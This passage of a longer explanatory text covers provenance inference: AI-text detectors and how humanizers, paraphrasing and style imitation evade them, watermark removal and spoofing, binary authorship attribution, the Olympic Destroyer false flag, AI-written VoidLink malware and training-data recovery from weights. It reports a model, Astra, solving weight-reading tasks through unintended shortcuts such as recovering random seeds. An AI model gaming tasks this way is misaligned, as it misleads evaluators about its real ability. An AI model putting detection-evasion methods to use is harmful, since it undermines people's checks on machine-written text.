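The reply works well for judging a social media account with hundreds of posts but is less helpful to a teacher with one essay. A longer essay contains more evidence, but its sentences depend on each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent sentences would. Collecting more of the student's essays helps only if the student used AI for all of them or for none.

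### Error rates in recent tests

Several groups have measured Pangram's reliability on different kinds of text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used news, blogs, reviews, résumés and novels, along with machine versions by four models. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested it on passages by 99 well-known authors and on AI passages written either from a basic prompt or in imitation of one of these authors. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested it on the text of mathematical proofs, extracted from PDF files. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, combined 24 public datasets.

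| Test | Pangram version | Human texts flagged as AI | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 2025 version | 0 of 1,992 | 1.3–2.7% |
| Epoch AI, basic prompt | 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0% |
| Epoch AI, imitation | 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 10% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5–79.8% |
| *SnapJudge* | 4 | not comparable | 68% |
| Desai and colleagues | 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 3% |

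False positives were very rare in all of these tests, but the share of machine texts missed varied greatly. A "machine-written" result from Pangram is therefore much stronger evidence than a "human" result.

A detector with no false positives in 9,687 texts could still have a true false positive rate of up to about 0.03%. At that rate, a flag from a detector that catches 97% of machine text would have a likelihood ratio of more than 3,000, enough to outweigh even a fairly low base rate. In 2026 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS used Pangram to screen one of its tracks and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review. At the 0.02% error rate that Nakajima and Mizuno measured, fewer than one of those rejections would be a mistake.

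That calculation assumes that the detector's error rate is the same on today's submissions as on the older texts used to measure it. Researchers mostly use texts from before ChatGPT because they can be sure that people wrote them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged none of its abstracts from 2013–2015 but 14.9% of those from 2023–2025. Many of the recent flags are probably correct, but nobody knows how many.

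Other commercial detectors were generally less reliable. In Epoch AI's test, GPTZero also flagged no human texts, but Originality.ai flagged 10% of the human fiction. Short texts are harder for all of them. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human passages under 50 words, depending on the genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%.

### New models and old detectors

Detecting machine-written text is an open-set problem, because companies keep releasing models that no detector has been trained on. Nakajima and Mizuno measured how much this matters by training classifiers only on a company's earlier models and testing them on texts rewritten by its newer ones. The classifiers caught at least 85% of the rewrites by 18 of 20 new versions, but only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. These two models also differed most from their predecessors in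 vocabulary.

Classifiers trained on new models can fail on old ones too. Those trained on the three latest OpenAI models in the study caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Running a separate classifier for each of the 23 versions solves this problem but produces more false positives. Each classifier flags about 1% of human abstracts, and since they don't all flag the same ones, together they flagged 11.9%. A single classifier trained on all the versions flagged only 0.8% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

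Pangram's failures can also be temporary. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that shortly after the release of GPT-5.4, Pangram 3.2 labelled 66% of the model's abstracts as fully human. Version 3.3.2 did much better, presumably because the company had added GPT-5.4 examples to the training data. Any published error rate therefore applies only to the detector version and models tested.

### Disguised and mixed writing

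Paraphrasing was already an effective way to evade detection in 2023. Sadasivan and colleagues had a second model rewrite machine text several times, and the AUROC of detectors that relied on predictability fell from 96.5% to 25.2%. Companies now sell "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text to avoid detection. When Jabarian and Imas ran AI text through one called StealthGPT, GPTZero missed about half or more of the texts in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones.

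Results for newer humanizers conflict. Pangram says its Pangram 4 detector catches 98.83% of texts from 13 common humanizers, according to The Decoder. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that both Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of its humanized abstracts. Both results could be right, since the tests used different texts and tools. Pangram also says some of its internal models catch nearly all humanized text, but it doesn't use them because they wrongly flag more human writing.

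Evading a detector doesn't require a special tool, either. Epoch AI gave models five passages by an author and asked for a new one in the same style. Pangram missed 25% of the resulting scientific texts, and 48% of those written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

When a person and a machine wrote a text together, what counts as a detection error depends on how AI text is defined. One dataset used by Desai and colleagues includes human documents in which a model changed a median of only 2% of the words, and it labels their prose as AI. Pangram has a separate category for AI-assisted text and applies it only when the editing passes a threshold. Classifying a lightly edited document as human can therefore be a miss under the dataset's labels but correct under Pangram's definition.

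This matters when a school bans AI-written essays but allows grammar checkers. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged 64–80% of human abstracts that a model had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays written before ChatGPT. Pangram's false positive rate was very low when only "AI" verdicts counted as AI use, but much higher when "mixed" verdicts counted too. GPTZero's rate was also very low and rose only a little when mixed verdicts counted, but rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted less confident verdicts. A school that treats a mixed verdict as proof of cheating therefore can't rely on the low error rates in the table above.

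A person can also write up a machine's ideas in their own words. Desai and colleagues tested whether models could detect this. In a small sample of such texts, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon both correctly identified all of the prose as human, but Claude attributed the ideas to AI for 98% of the texts and Gemini for only 30%.

### Experienced readers and non-native writers

People with enough practice can be excellent at detecting machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired readers to judge 300 English non-fiction articles. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing misjudged only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or humanized. These readers relied heavily on particular words but also noticed more complex features. Their success doesn't show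 that a teacher judging alone would do as well, because the vote cancels out individual mistakes and the models tested are now about two years old.

Early detectors were unfair to people writing in a second language. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which commercial detectors flagged as machine-written 48–76% of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. This may be because learners use common words and simple constructions, which gives their writing low perplexity.

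Newer results are more encouraging. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a website for English learners, and correcting the grammar made no difference. Pangram (2026) reports that version 3.3 of its own detector produced fewer false positives on non-native English than version 3.2, but this is the company's own claim, and the rate could still be higher for some groups of writers even if it is low overall. For text in other languages, the more obvious problem is missed AI writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that Pangram 4 detected only 71% of the non-English machine texts in a benchmark.

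### Estimating how much AI writing there is

Researchers can estimate how many texts in a collection involved AI without knowing which ones. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues did this for biomedical abstracts in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024). They borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths during the Covid pandemic, which compare deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

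The researchers counted how many of 14 million abstracts contained each word, then extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict each word's frequency in 2024. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. For more common words, the difference in percentage points is more informative. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected. If language models caused the increase, they must have helped with at least 4.5% of abstracts, since at least that many would otherwise not have contained the word.

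Combining words gives a higher minimum estimate. The share of abstracts with at least one of 222 rarer words was 11.1 percentage points above the expected level. A separate group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 11.0 points. These figures come from a preprint, and the published version raised the minimum for 2024 to 13.5%, according to Nakajima and Mizuno.

Vocabulary also changes for other reasons, but those changes usually involve different kinds of words. In earlier years the excess words were mostly about subjects, such as "ebola", "zika" and "pandemic". In 2024 they were almost all style words, which, like function words, depend less on the topic. Some of the increase could still come from people who picked up these words by reading AI text, in which case the figure wouldn't be a strict minimum.

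The same group's *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) describes a tighter bound. Let β be the share of papers written with AI help, h the share of human papers containing a word and m the share of AI-assisted papers containing it. The observed share, f, is then

f = (1 − β)h + βm, so β = (f − h) / (m − h)

Nobody knows what fraction m of machine-written abstracts contain a given word, but it can't be more than 1. The machine-written share of all abstracts, β, is therefore at least (f − h)/(1 − h), where f is the fraction of abstracts that contain the word and h is the fraction expected without machine-written text. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. The original method, f − h, gives a minimum of 17% for β, and the tighter one gives 0.17/0.67, or about 25%.

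Yet finding "these" in a particular abstract is very weak evidence of how its author wrote it. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.33, or about 3. A trace can therefore support a good estimate for a million texts even when it is almost useless for judging one.

Even fairly bad detectors can serve the same purpose if researchers know their error rates. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* ran a free detector on web pages from a control period, before machine text was common. It flagged 1,593 of 20,100 pages, or 7.9%. Pangram 4 flagged only two, neither among the 1,593, so the free detector's flags were almost certainly mistakes. If this detector catches 70% of machine text and flags 20% of pages from a later year, the same formula, with flags in place of a word, gives (0.20 − 0.079)/(0.70 − 0.079), or about 19% AI pages. Some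 of the flagged pages would be human-written, but the estimated total could still be about right.

### Watermarks

A company can deliberately add a *watermark* to its model's text, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but a suitable program can detect. Sadasivan and colleagues describe a common scheme, introduced by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023. Before the model chooses each token, a secret rule uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The model then favours green tokens. Anyone who knows the rule can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

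If half the vocabulary is green each time, a 200-token text by a person who doesn't know the lists should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 would be nearly six standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 10 million texts. The watermark also increases the total variation distance between machine and human text, so detection can remain reliable even if the model otherwise writes like a person.

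Paraphrasing can remove a watermark, because the new words no longer follow the lists. Sadasivan and colleagues reduced the detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7% by repeatedly paraphrasing passages of about 300 tokens. They also showed that an attacker could query the model many times to learn which tokens it favoured, then write text that appeared to carry the watermark. Such text could make it look as if a company's model had produced something offensive.

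A more basic problem is that watermarks work only if the producer cooperates. Anyone can avoid them by using a model from a company that doesn't add them, or by running an open model on their own computer. If half of all machine text carried a watermark, not finding one would only halve the odds that a machine wrote the text.

A company could also keep a copy of everything its model writes and search this database for a match, as Krishna and colleagues proposed in 2023. This method uses a record of the model's output instead of traces in the text, but it considerably reduces users' privacy. It can also incriminate an innocent writer. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that if a teacher asked the model to paraphrase an essay a student had written, the database would contain a close match for the student's essay.

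## Reading the making of a program from its compiled code

Programmers write a program as text, called *source code*, in a language such as C. A tool called a *compiler* then translates it into machine instructions and produces a file called a *binary*. Companies usually sell only the binary, and malware arrives as one too, so an investigator often has nothing else to examine.

Compiling discards the comments, the layout and usually the names of variables inside functions. Error messages survive because the program has to display them, and function names often survive in a list called the symbol table unless the developer *strips* the binary by removing this list. Rosenblum, Zhu and Miller, who made an early attempt to identify programmers from binaries, therefore slightly overstated the loss when they wrote that compiled programs keep "none of the surface characteristics" used to attribute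 source code.

Many compilers also rearrange a program to make it faster, which is called optimization. Ali, Bilgis and colleagues (2025), in *Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?*, give the example of a loop that counts k down from 3 to 1. At each step it subtracts 1 from a number m if k is odd and adds 2k if k is even. The compiler can work out all three steps in advance and replace the loop with the equivalent of

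```c
m -= 1;   /* k was 3 */
m += 4;   /* k was 2 */
m -= 1;   /* k was 1 */
```

The loop, the test for odd numbers and k have disappeared. Someone with only the binary couldn't tell whether the programmer wrote a loop or these three lines.

### Which compiler built it

A compiler leaves its own traces because there are usually several ways to write the same operation in machine instructions, and different compilers tend to use different ones. To add 5 to a variable, for example, a compiler can copy the variable and then add 5, or use a single instruction intended for calculating memory addresses.

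Rosenblum, Miller and Zhu (2011), in *Recovering the Toolchain Provenance of Binary Code*, tested how well these preferences identify the compiler. They compiled 175 programs with nine compiler versions from three families (GNU, Intel and Microsoft), at low and high optimization levels, producing 2,686 binaries. Because each program went through every applicable compiler, a classifier couldn't succeed by learning what the programs did. Scott's proposal to make tablets under deliberately varied conditions follows the same logic.

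The researchers described each function in a binary by its short instruction sequences and the pattern of jumps between them. They ranked more than a million such features by their mutual information with the compiler and kept the best 20,000. One classifier classified each function separately, and another also used the neighbouring functions, which usually come from the same compiler.

| Question | Each function alone | With neighbouring functions |
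|---|---|---|
| Compiler family | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Optimization level | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Compiler version | 61.6% | 91.9% |

The compiler version is harder to identify, partly because some versions produce the same output. Microsoft's Visual Studio 2003 and 2008 produced bit-for-bit identical code for up to 70% of the functions they compiled.

The errors were unevenly spread. In one version of the test, the classifier made no mistakes on 84% of the binaries but mislabelled a few almost from start to finish. Other apparent errors were correct answers. Some compilers add ready-made library code to the end of a program, and the classifier detected that this code had a different origin, which counted as an error under the researchers' labels.

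These results are old, and the test was closed-set. A classifier trained on nine compilers will assign code from a tenth to one of the nine.

### Which programmer wrote it

Identifying the programmer is harder, since the compiler has rewritten everything the programmer typed. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015) reported very good results. They used entries to Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone solves the same problems, so that differences between programs would come from the programmers rather than the task. They ran each binary through a *decompiler*, which translates machine instructions into approximate source code, and trained a classifier on features of the instructions and the decompiled code.

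The classifier picked the right programmer 96% of the time from 100 candidates and 83% of the time from 600. An earlier method was right 51% of the time with 191 candidates. More skilled programmers were easier to identify, perhaps because they had developed habits of their own. Accuracy was 65% for 50 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, where projects often include other people's code.

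Ali and colleagues tried to replicate the contest results with the original software. They couldn't use the original data, which Caliskan and colleagues had withheld for privacy reasons, so they assembled a similar collection. With 20 candidates, their accuracy was 82%, compared with 99% in the original study. With 100 candidates, it was 63%, compared with 96%.

They then looked at what the classifier had learned. One tool in the software treated the whole file as machine instructions, including the parts that contain text and tables. Of the 33 most useful features from this tool, 29 came from data it had misread as code. Six of these came from source file names, which the compiler had copied into the binary and which included the contestant's username, so the classifier was in effect using the author's name to identify the author.

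When Ali and colleagues restricted the tool to real instructions, accuracy with 20 candidates fell from 82% to 68%. For optimized programs it fell from about 80% to between 54% and 57%. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so some personal style seems to survive compilation, though much less than the original figures suggested. Only the original data could show how much the same flaw inflated the original 96%.

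Both studies also mostly assume that the analyst knows which compiler was used and that the programmer is on the list of candidates. Rosenblum and colleagues' results make the first assumption fairly safe, but the second is not. If there were only an even chance that the programmer was among the 100 candidates, a method with 63% accuracy would name the right person about 31% of the time. Caliskan and colleagues did try one case in which the programmer might not be on the list, using programs by four members of a hacker forum, three of whom they had enough samples to model. The method correctly attributed the programs by those three and ruled them all out for the fourth. This is encouraging, but the test was very small.

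### Borrowing another programmer's style

Source code contains far more evidence of who wrote it than compiled code does, and methods based on source code have reached 92% accuracy with 8,903 programmers. But these methods are easy to fool. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) describes software that makes small edits to a program without changing what it does, such as replacing one kind of loop with another. After each edit, the software checks the scores an attribution method gives every candidate programmer, then continues with the most promising sequences of edits.

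They tested the software against two leading methods on code by 204 programmers. The methods' accuracy fell from 90% and 88% to about 1%. In most cases the software altered fewer than five lines, in programs that averaged 74 lines. Fifteen students and professionals who tried to tell altered programs from untouched ones were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The software could also imitate a chosen person's coding style. In tests on 20 programmers, given two samples of the target's code, it made one person's program pass for another's in 77% of attempts against one attribution method and 81% against the other. These figures assume that the imitator can query the attribution method repeatedly. When the imitator had to train a substitute for it instead, the success rate was 52%, which is still high enough to make an accusation based on coding style risky.

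Compiling would undo some of these disguises. In C, "for" and "while" loops often become the same machine instructions, so swapping them would hide nothing in the binary. Someone imitating another programmer's binaries would need to make changes that the compiler preserves.

### Source code that matches exactly

Video game enthusiasts use *matching decompilation* to reconstruct the source code of old games, partly so that they can add improvements such as widescreen display. They write a piece of source code, compile it with the compiler and settings that the original developers used, and compare the result with the game. If any byte differs, they revise the code and try again.

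Working out how a program was made from its compiled code used to take enormous patience. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that AI now does it easily. The task suits an AI agent well because a computer can check each attempt by comparing two files, so the agent doesn't need a human to judge whether it was right.

The website decomp.dev had tracked the progress of such projects since 2024, according to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*. In October 2026 its creator announced that the public index would close. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports that it was closing because AI had "broken the community aspect" of the work.

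An exact match sounds like proof that someone has recovered the original source, but it isn't. Consider two versions of a function in C:

```c
/* Version 1 */
int late_fee(int days) {
    /* Temporary rate. Ask Maria before release. */
    const int daily_fee = 5;
    return days * daily_fee;
}

/* Version 2 */
int f(int x) {
    return 5 * x;
}
```

With ordinary optimization, a compiler turns both versions into the same instructions for multiplying a number by 5. If the developers have stripped the function names, the binary contains nothing about fees, days or Maria. Version 2 would pass the matching test even if the developers wrote version 1.

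Both versions produce this binary with certainty, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the binary gives no evidence for one over the other. Someone might still find version 1 more plausible because professional programmers rarely call a function "f", but that judgement relies on knowledge of programmers. An AI that supplies sensible names and comments makes the code easier to read, but a reader could easily mistake them for recovered ones. If the model had seen the original source in training, it might even supply the right names, but from memory rather than from the game.

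A match shows that the new source does what the original did, at least when compiled in the same way. A match across thousands of functions is also good evidence that the enthusiasts have the right compiler and settings, except where two compiler versions produce the same code, as the two versions of Visual Studio often did.

### A false flag at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Analysts named it Olympic Destroyer and quickly disagreed about who had made it. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, a report by the security company Kaspersky, recounts that one company found links to Chinese groups and another found similarities to Lazarus, a group widely believed to be North Korean. The Washington Post cited anonymous American officials who blamed Russian military intelligence.

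Kaspersky's own software then found what looked like decisive evidence. Microsoft's development tools write a hidden list, the *Rich header*, into most programs they build. It records which tools were used and how many pieces each one produced. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-deleting component was identical to one in earlier Lazarus malware and matched no other file, harmless or malicious, that Kaspersky knew of.

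A header is just a string of bytes, so anyone with a copy of the Lazarus malware could paste its header into another program. This would produce a perfect match as reliably as Lazarus's authorship would. The likelihood ratio would be enormous if the only alternatives were that Lazarus had built the program or that an unrelated group had built it in the normal way, but those alternatives leave out copying. A forger would also prefer a header unique to Lazarus, since a common one would not incriminate any particular group.

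Some of Kaspersky's researchers were suspicious because Lazarus had no obvious motive and usually worked differently, so they compared the header with the code it was supposed to describe. According to a second Securelist article, the header belonged to a program built with Visual Studio 6, but the malware referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when that version came out. The malware also began with a startup routine that only Visual Studio 2010 produces.

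Kaspersky's researchers checked this by decompiling the program and rebuilding it with Visual Studio 2010. The rebuilt version was nearly identical to the malware, but its header was completely different. The new header listed 72 pieces compiled from C and C++ with the 2010 tools, while the malware's header listed none. The researchers concluded that somebody had deliberately copied the header into the malware.

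Like a forger who puts new paint on an old canvas, the attackers changed one trace of the program's origin and left others that contradicted it. The altered header would probably not have misled Rosenblum and colleagues' method, which uses only the instructions. To fake those as well, the attackers would have had to build the program with the old tools, which would have been more work but feasible.

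Kaspersky also found a later version of the same component with what appeared to be its genuine header. Its timestamp gives a compilation time of 10:42 GMT on the day of the attack, more than an hour and a half after the hotels in Pyeongchang were hit. The researchers suspected that the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake the header.

Exposing the fake removed the best evidence against Lazarus but didn't identify the attackers. Lazarus could in principle have framed itself clumsily to look innocent, though Kaspersky thought this unlikely. Kaspersky also noticed some similarities with Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, but considered that someone might be trying to frame Sofacy too, and gave no firm answer.

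In October 2020 an American grand jury charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) names them as Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov, Anatoliy Kovalev, Artem Ochichenko and Petr Pliskin. It accuses Andrienko and Pliskin of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer. These are accusations, not convictions, and the announcement doesn't explain how investigators linked the malware to the two men.

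### How many people made VoidLink?

Experts misjudged how VoidLink was made, even though nobody had planted a false trace in it. VoidLink is a large piece of Linux malware that the security company Check Point discovered in December 2025. Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink*, published on 13 January 2026, based its assessment mainly on the malware. It describes "developers" who were highly expert in several programming languages and suggests that they intended a commercial product. The company later wrote that the program had seemed to be "a larger development effort by an advanced actor".

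A week later, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) gave a very different account, concluding that one person had probably directed an AI coding tool to write almost all of the program. It based this on files the developer had accidentally left on an open server, including source code, plans and test reports. Such files are *process records*, evidence kept while something is being made, as opposed to the finished product.

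Check Point had watched new versions of VoidLink appear much faster than its plans called for. The plans divided the work among three teams over more than 30 weeks, which at first strengthened the mistaken impression that a well-resourced organization had built it. The earliest plan was dated 27 November 2025, and a test report dated 4 December described a working program with more than 88,000 lines of code, which would mean over 12,000 lines a day.

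Other files indicated that the three teams had probably never existed, which explained the discrepancy. The AI tool had automatically saved parts of the developer's instructions, and the plans had the uniform, very detailed style of a language model's writing. The source code followed the coding rules in those plans so closely that Check Point had little doubt it had been written from them.

Check Point also gave the recovered specifications to an AI model, using the same coding tool, and the model produced code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content. On its own, this experiment would show only that an AI could have written such a program, since a team of people working from the same specifications might have produced something similar. The dated files make the AI explanation convincing. Their dates could have been forged, but the developer had little reason to falsify records that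 nobody else was supposed to see.

The original inference would have been reasonable a few years earlier. A team was once much more likely than one person to produce a program this large and well designed, so its size and quality were strong evidence for a team. AI coding tools weakened that evidence by making one person far more likely to produce such a program, without changing anything in the program that an analyst could measure. The analysts were comparing it with programs they already knew, most of which people had written without much help.

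The correction therefore came from a rare view of the developer's working files, not from a better analysis of the binary. Seeing several versions over time helped by showing how quickly the program was growing, but Check Point says it learned how the program was really made only from the files. More careful developers may have built similar programs with AI and left no such files behind, so known cases are a poor guide to how common these programs are.

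### Recognizing AI-written code

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* describes AI's role as "often invisible in the finished artifact" and gives VoidLink as an example. Detectors that work well on prose don't solve this problem, and their error rates may not hold for code. There are far fewer sensible ways to write a function that multiplies by 5 than to write an essay, so a person and a machine are more likely to write it the same way.

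Layout is a particularly fragile clue. In one of Quiring and colleagues' tests, a classifier that used only layout identified 27.5% of the 204 programmers, but 4.5% after a standard formatting tool had tidied the code. A detector of AI-written code that relied on spacing and indentation would have the same weakness, and many programmers run formatting tools automatically.

Compiling makes detection harder still. Suppose a model puts a comment above 90% of its functions and human programmers do so above 30% of theirs. A comment in the source code then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the model. The compiler removes comments, so the binary lacks this evidence. As in the chain of copyists, a later step can't restore what an earlier one lacked. If human and AI code go through the same compiler, the best possible detector for binaries can therefore do no better than the best one for source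 code.

The developer's instructions can also hide a model's habits. In Check Point's experiment, the choice of model still affected the code's style, but detailed specifications left the model less room for interpretation. When a person sets the naming rules, structure and tests, and a model writes all the code, some of the style still comes from the person. An analyst who used that style to identify the programmer might name the right person but wrongly conclude that they wrote the code themselves.

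## Recovering training data and settings from a network's weights

A trained neural network is also a program, but nobody wrote its most important part by hand. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, thousands to billions of numbers that training sets. Training begins with random weights. Software then runs the network on a few examples, measures the error and changes the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many thousands of times. In the simplest version, each update is

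new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

where the gradient measures how quickly the error rises as each weight increases. The finished weights therefore depend on the random start, the training data and settings such as the step size. Many developers publish a model's weights but say little about the rest.

*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes how researchers have begun to treat published weights as data. Someone who has only the weights can sometimes recover part of the training history exactly, but other parts are provably ambiguous.

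### Finding the random seed

The most complete recovery so far was unintended. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave language models the weights of small networks and asked the models to read, repair or change the networks. In one task, the researchers shuffled the outputs of a classifier of cat and dog breeds, and the model had to match each output to its breed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes solved such tasks by working out the random numbers that training had started from.

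A computer's random numbers usually come from a generator, an algorithm that computes a long sequence from a starting number called the *seed*. Anyone who knows the algorithm and the seed can reproduce the whole sequence. The software behind these networks used a common generator, the Mersenne Twister, and turned its output into starting weights with the formula

w = b(2u − 1)

where b depends only on the size of the layer, and u is a fraction between 0 and 1 made from 24 bits of the generator's output. If u had only 3 bits and b were 0.5, a weight of 0.125 would mean that u was 5/8, so the bits were 101.

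This works only for weights that training never changed, since any update replaces the original value. These networks had some such weights. A weight can stay unchanged if, for example, it is attached to a pixel that is black in every training image.

The generator has an internal state of 19,968 bits. Each output bit shows whether the sum of certain state bits is odd or even, so every known output bit gives a linear equation. Suppose the state had three bits, a, b and c. If a + b is odd, b + c is even and a + b + c is even, then a is 0 and b and c are 1. In one network, Astra solved the same kind of problem with 833 unchanged weights, which gave 19,992 equations. Together with 31 relations that always hold inside the generator, these determined all 19,968 bits. Astra then ran the generator's seeding procedure backwards to get the seed, regenerated the starting weights and read off the hidden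 answers.

On other networks, Astra tried seeds one after another. There were about 4.3 billion possible seeds, and in two cases it found the right one after 0.3 billion and 1.2 billion attempts. Three searches in another task covered every possible seed and found nothing. Astra tried to recover the seed 25 times in all and succeeded 15 times.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani didn't count these solutions and rebuilt the tasks so that the method no longer worked. Astra named the shuffled outputs correctly for four of five networks before the change and for none of the five afterwards.

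In another task, Astra had to judge proposed repairs to a damaged network without seeing the healthy original, and it exploited the way the researchers had saved some of the proposals. They had made these by moving each damaged weight part of the way towards its healthy value, and had saved the results with more digits than the original had.

Suppose healthy weights have two decimal places, and a proposed repair changes a damaged weight from 0.52 to 0.415, a change of −0.105. If that is 70% of the full change, the full change is −0.15 and the healthy weight is 0.37. If it is 60%, the healthy weight is 0.345, which has too many decimal places. One weight is weak evidence, and half the right percentage also gives two decimal places, since 35% would make the healthy weight 0.22. In the real files, which stored numbers in a binary format, half the right percentage fitted only some of the weights,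 so the right percentage fitted best overall. Astra used this method in 61 of 110 attempts.

Both methods depend on software details that, like the flaws in a camera's sensor, nobody meant to be informative. The methods are easy to defeat once someone knows about them.

### Statistics of photographs nobody supplied

Many image networks contain normalization layers, which rescale each unit's output according to its mean and variance over the training data. The saved weights file usually includes both numbers for every unit, because the network needs them to run. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani show that these numbers can reveal how the colours in the training photographs varied together.

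Consider three units that read the red and green values of a pixel. One outputs red, another outputs green, and the third outputs their sum. The file gives their variances over the training photographs as 4, 1 and 7. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance, so

7 = 4 + 1 + 2 × covariance

and the covariance is 1. The correlation is 1/√(4 × 1), or 0.5, so pixels with more red also tended to have more green. Without the third unit, the covariance could have been anything from −2 to 2.

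This is useful if a camera later provides only red. The best straight-line guess for green is its mean plus 0.25 times red's deviation from its own mean. The variance of the error is 0.75, compared with 1 for a guess that ignores red.

Astra did this on a larger scale to adapt a classifier of 12 breeds to photographs with some of their colour values deleted. Each first-layer unit read 12 colour values, which have 78 variances and covariances. The network stored variances for 96 units, enough to solve for all 78. Astra used these 78 values to estimate the missing colours and wrote the estimates into the first layer. The adapted network passed in 49 of 50 cases, although Astra had seen no photographs.

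The calculation doesn't assume that the colours follow any particular distribution, but it needs accurate stored statistics and enough different units. Some developers fold the normalization into the weights before releasing a network, which removes the stored variances. Astra could still estimate the average colour of the training photographs from one such network, but only by assuming that certain discarded numbers had been close to zero. Judging by the fit, that assumption was only roughly true.

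Even a perfect covariance isn't enough to identify a single photograph, because many different collections have the same covariance. Finding out what a network learned about particular breeds was also harder. In a later version of the shuffled-output task with no names given, Astra correctly named 49 of 120 outputs across ten networks, compared with about 10 expected from random guessing. It got all 12 right for only one network.

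Some of these failures may be due to Astra's limits rather than missing information in the weights. Astra passed one of 15 difficult tasks that depended on unseen photographs, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 14. The tasks were chosen because Astra had done badly on them.

A correct answer can also be misleading. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that a language model may guess which dataset a network was trained on because it knows the popular public datasets. The guess could then be right mainly because the dataset is common, even if the model inferred little from the weights.

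### Reconstructing the training examples

In 2022 Haim and colleagues showed that some training images can be reconstructed from a network's weights. Their method applies to certain networks that sort images into two classes, if training continues long after the network gets every training image right. In theory, the weights then approach a state that satisfies

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ gᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

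up to an overall scale. Here θ is the list of all the weights, yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of image i, and gᵢ measures how the network's output for that image responds to each weight. The number λᵢ is zero except for images on the *margin*, the ones the network only just gets right. An attacker who knows θ can search for images and values of λ that make the two sides equal.

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Prior, No Leakage* that many different sets of training images can satisfy the equation for every weight. This is true even when there are more equations than unknowns, as there were for one network in later tests of the method. It had about 4 million weights, each giving one equation, and 500 training images of 3,072 colour values each, or about 1.5 million unknowns.

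Suppose two training images of the same class are identical except for one pixel, which has a brightness of 2 in one image and 6 in the other. Their λ values are 1 and 3. Each unit in these networks is either on or off for a given image, and suppose both images switch on the same units. The response g then changes in a straight line with the pixel's brightness, so only two totals matter:

- the sum of the λ values, 1 + 3 = 4
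- the brightnesses weighted by λ, 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 20

A single image with brightness 5 and a λ of 4 gives the same totals, so an attacker who found it instead of the original two would still satisfy the equation exactly. Refael and colleagues call this a merge.

One image can also be split into two. The image with brightness 5 can be replaced by one with brightness 4 and a λ of 3, and another with brightness 8 and a λ of 1, since 3 × 4 + 1 × 8 is also 20. There are infinitely many such pairs. The attacker doesn't know how many training images there were, so they can't rule out a split by counting images.

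The false images can be very far from the real ones. If a pixel is black in every training image, a two-layer network that has fully reached the limiting state ignores it. An image can then be split into two, one with that pixel's brightness at 1,000 and the other at −1,000, and the two still satisfy the conditions. Refael and colleagues argue that an attacker needs prior knowledge, such as the fact that brightness can't be negative, which would rule out this pair.

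They also find that more thorough training can make reconstruction harder. The black pixel's weights keep their random starting values while other weights continue to grow, so they matter progressively less. This leaves more room to change the pixel without switching any unit on or off. For directions absent from the training data, halving the remaining distance from the limiting state doubles the size of the split that their theorem guarantees.

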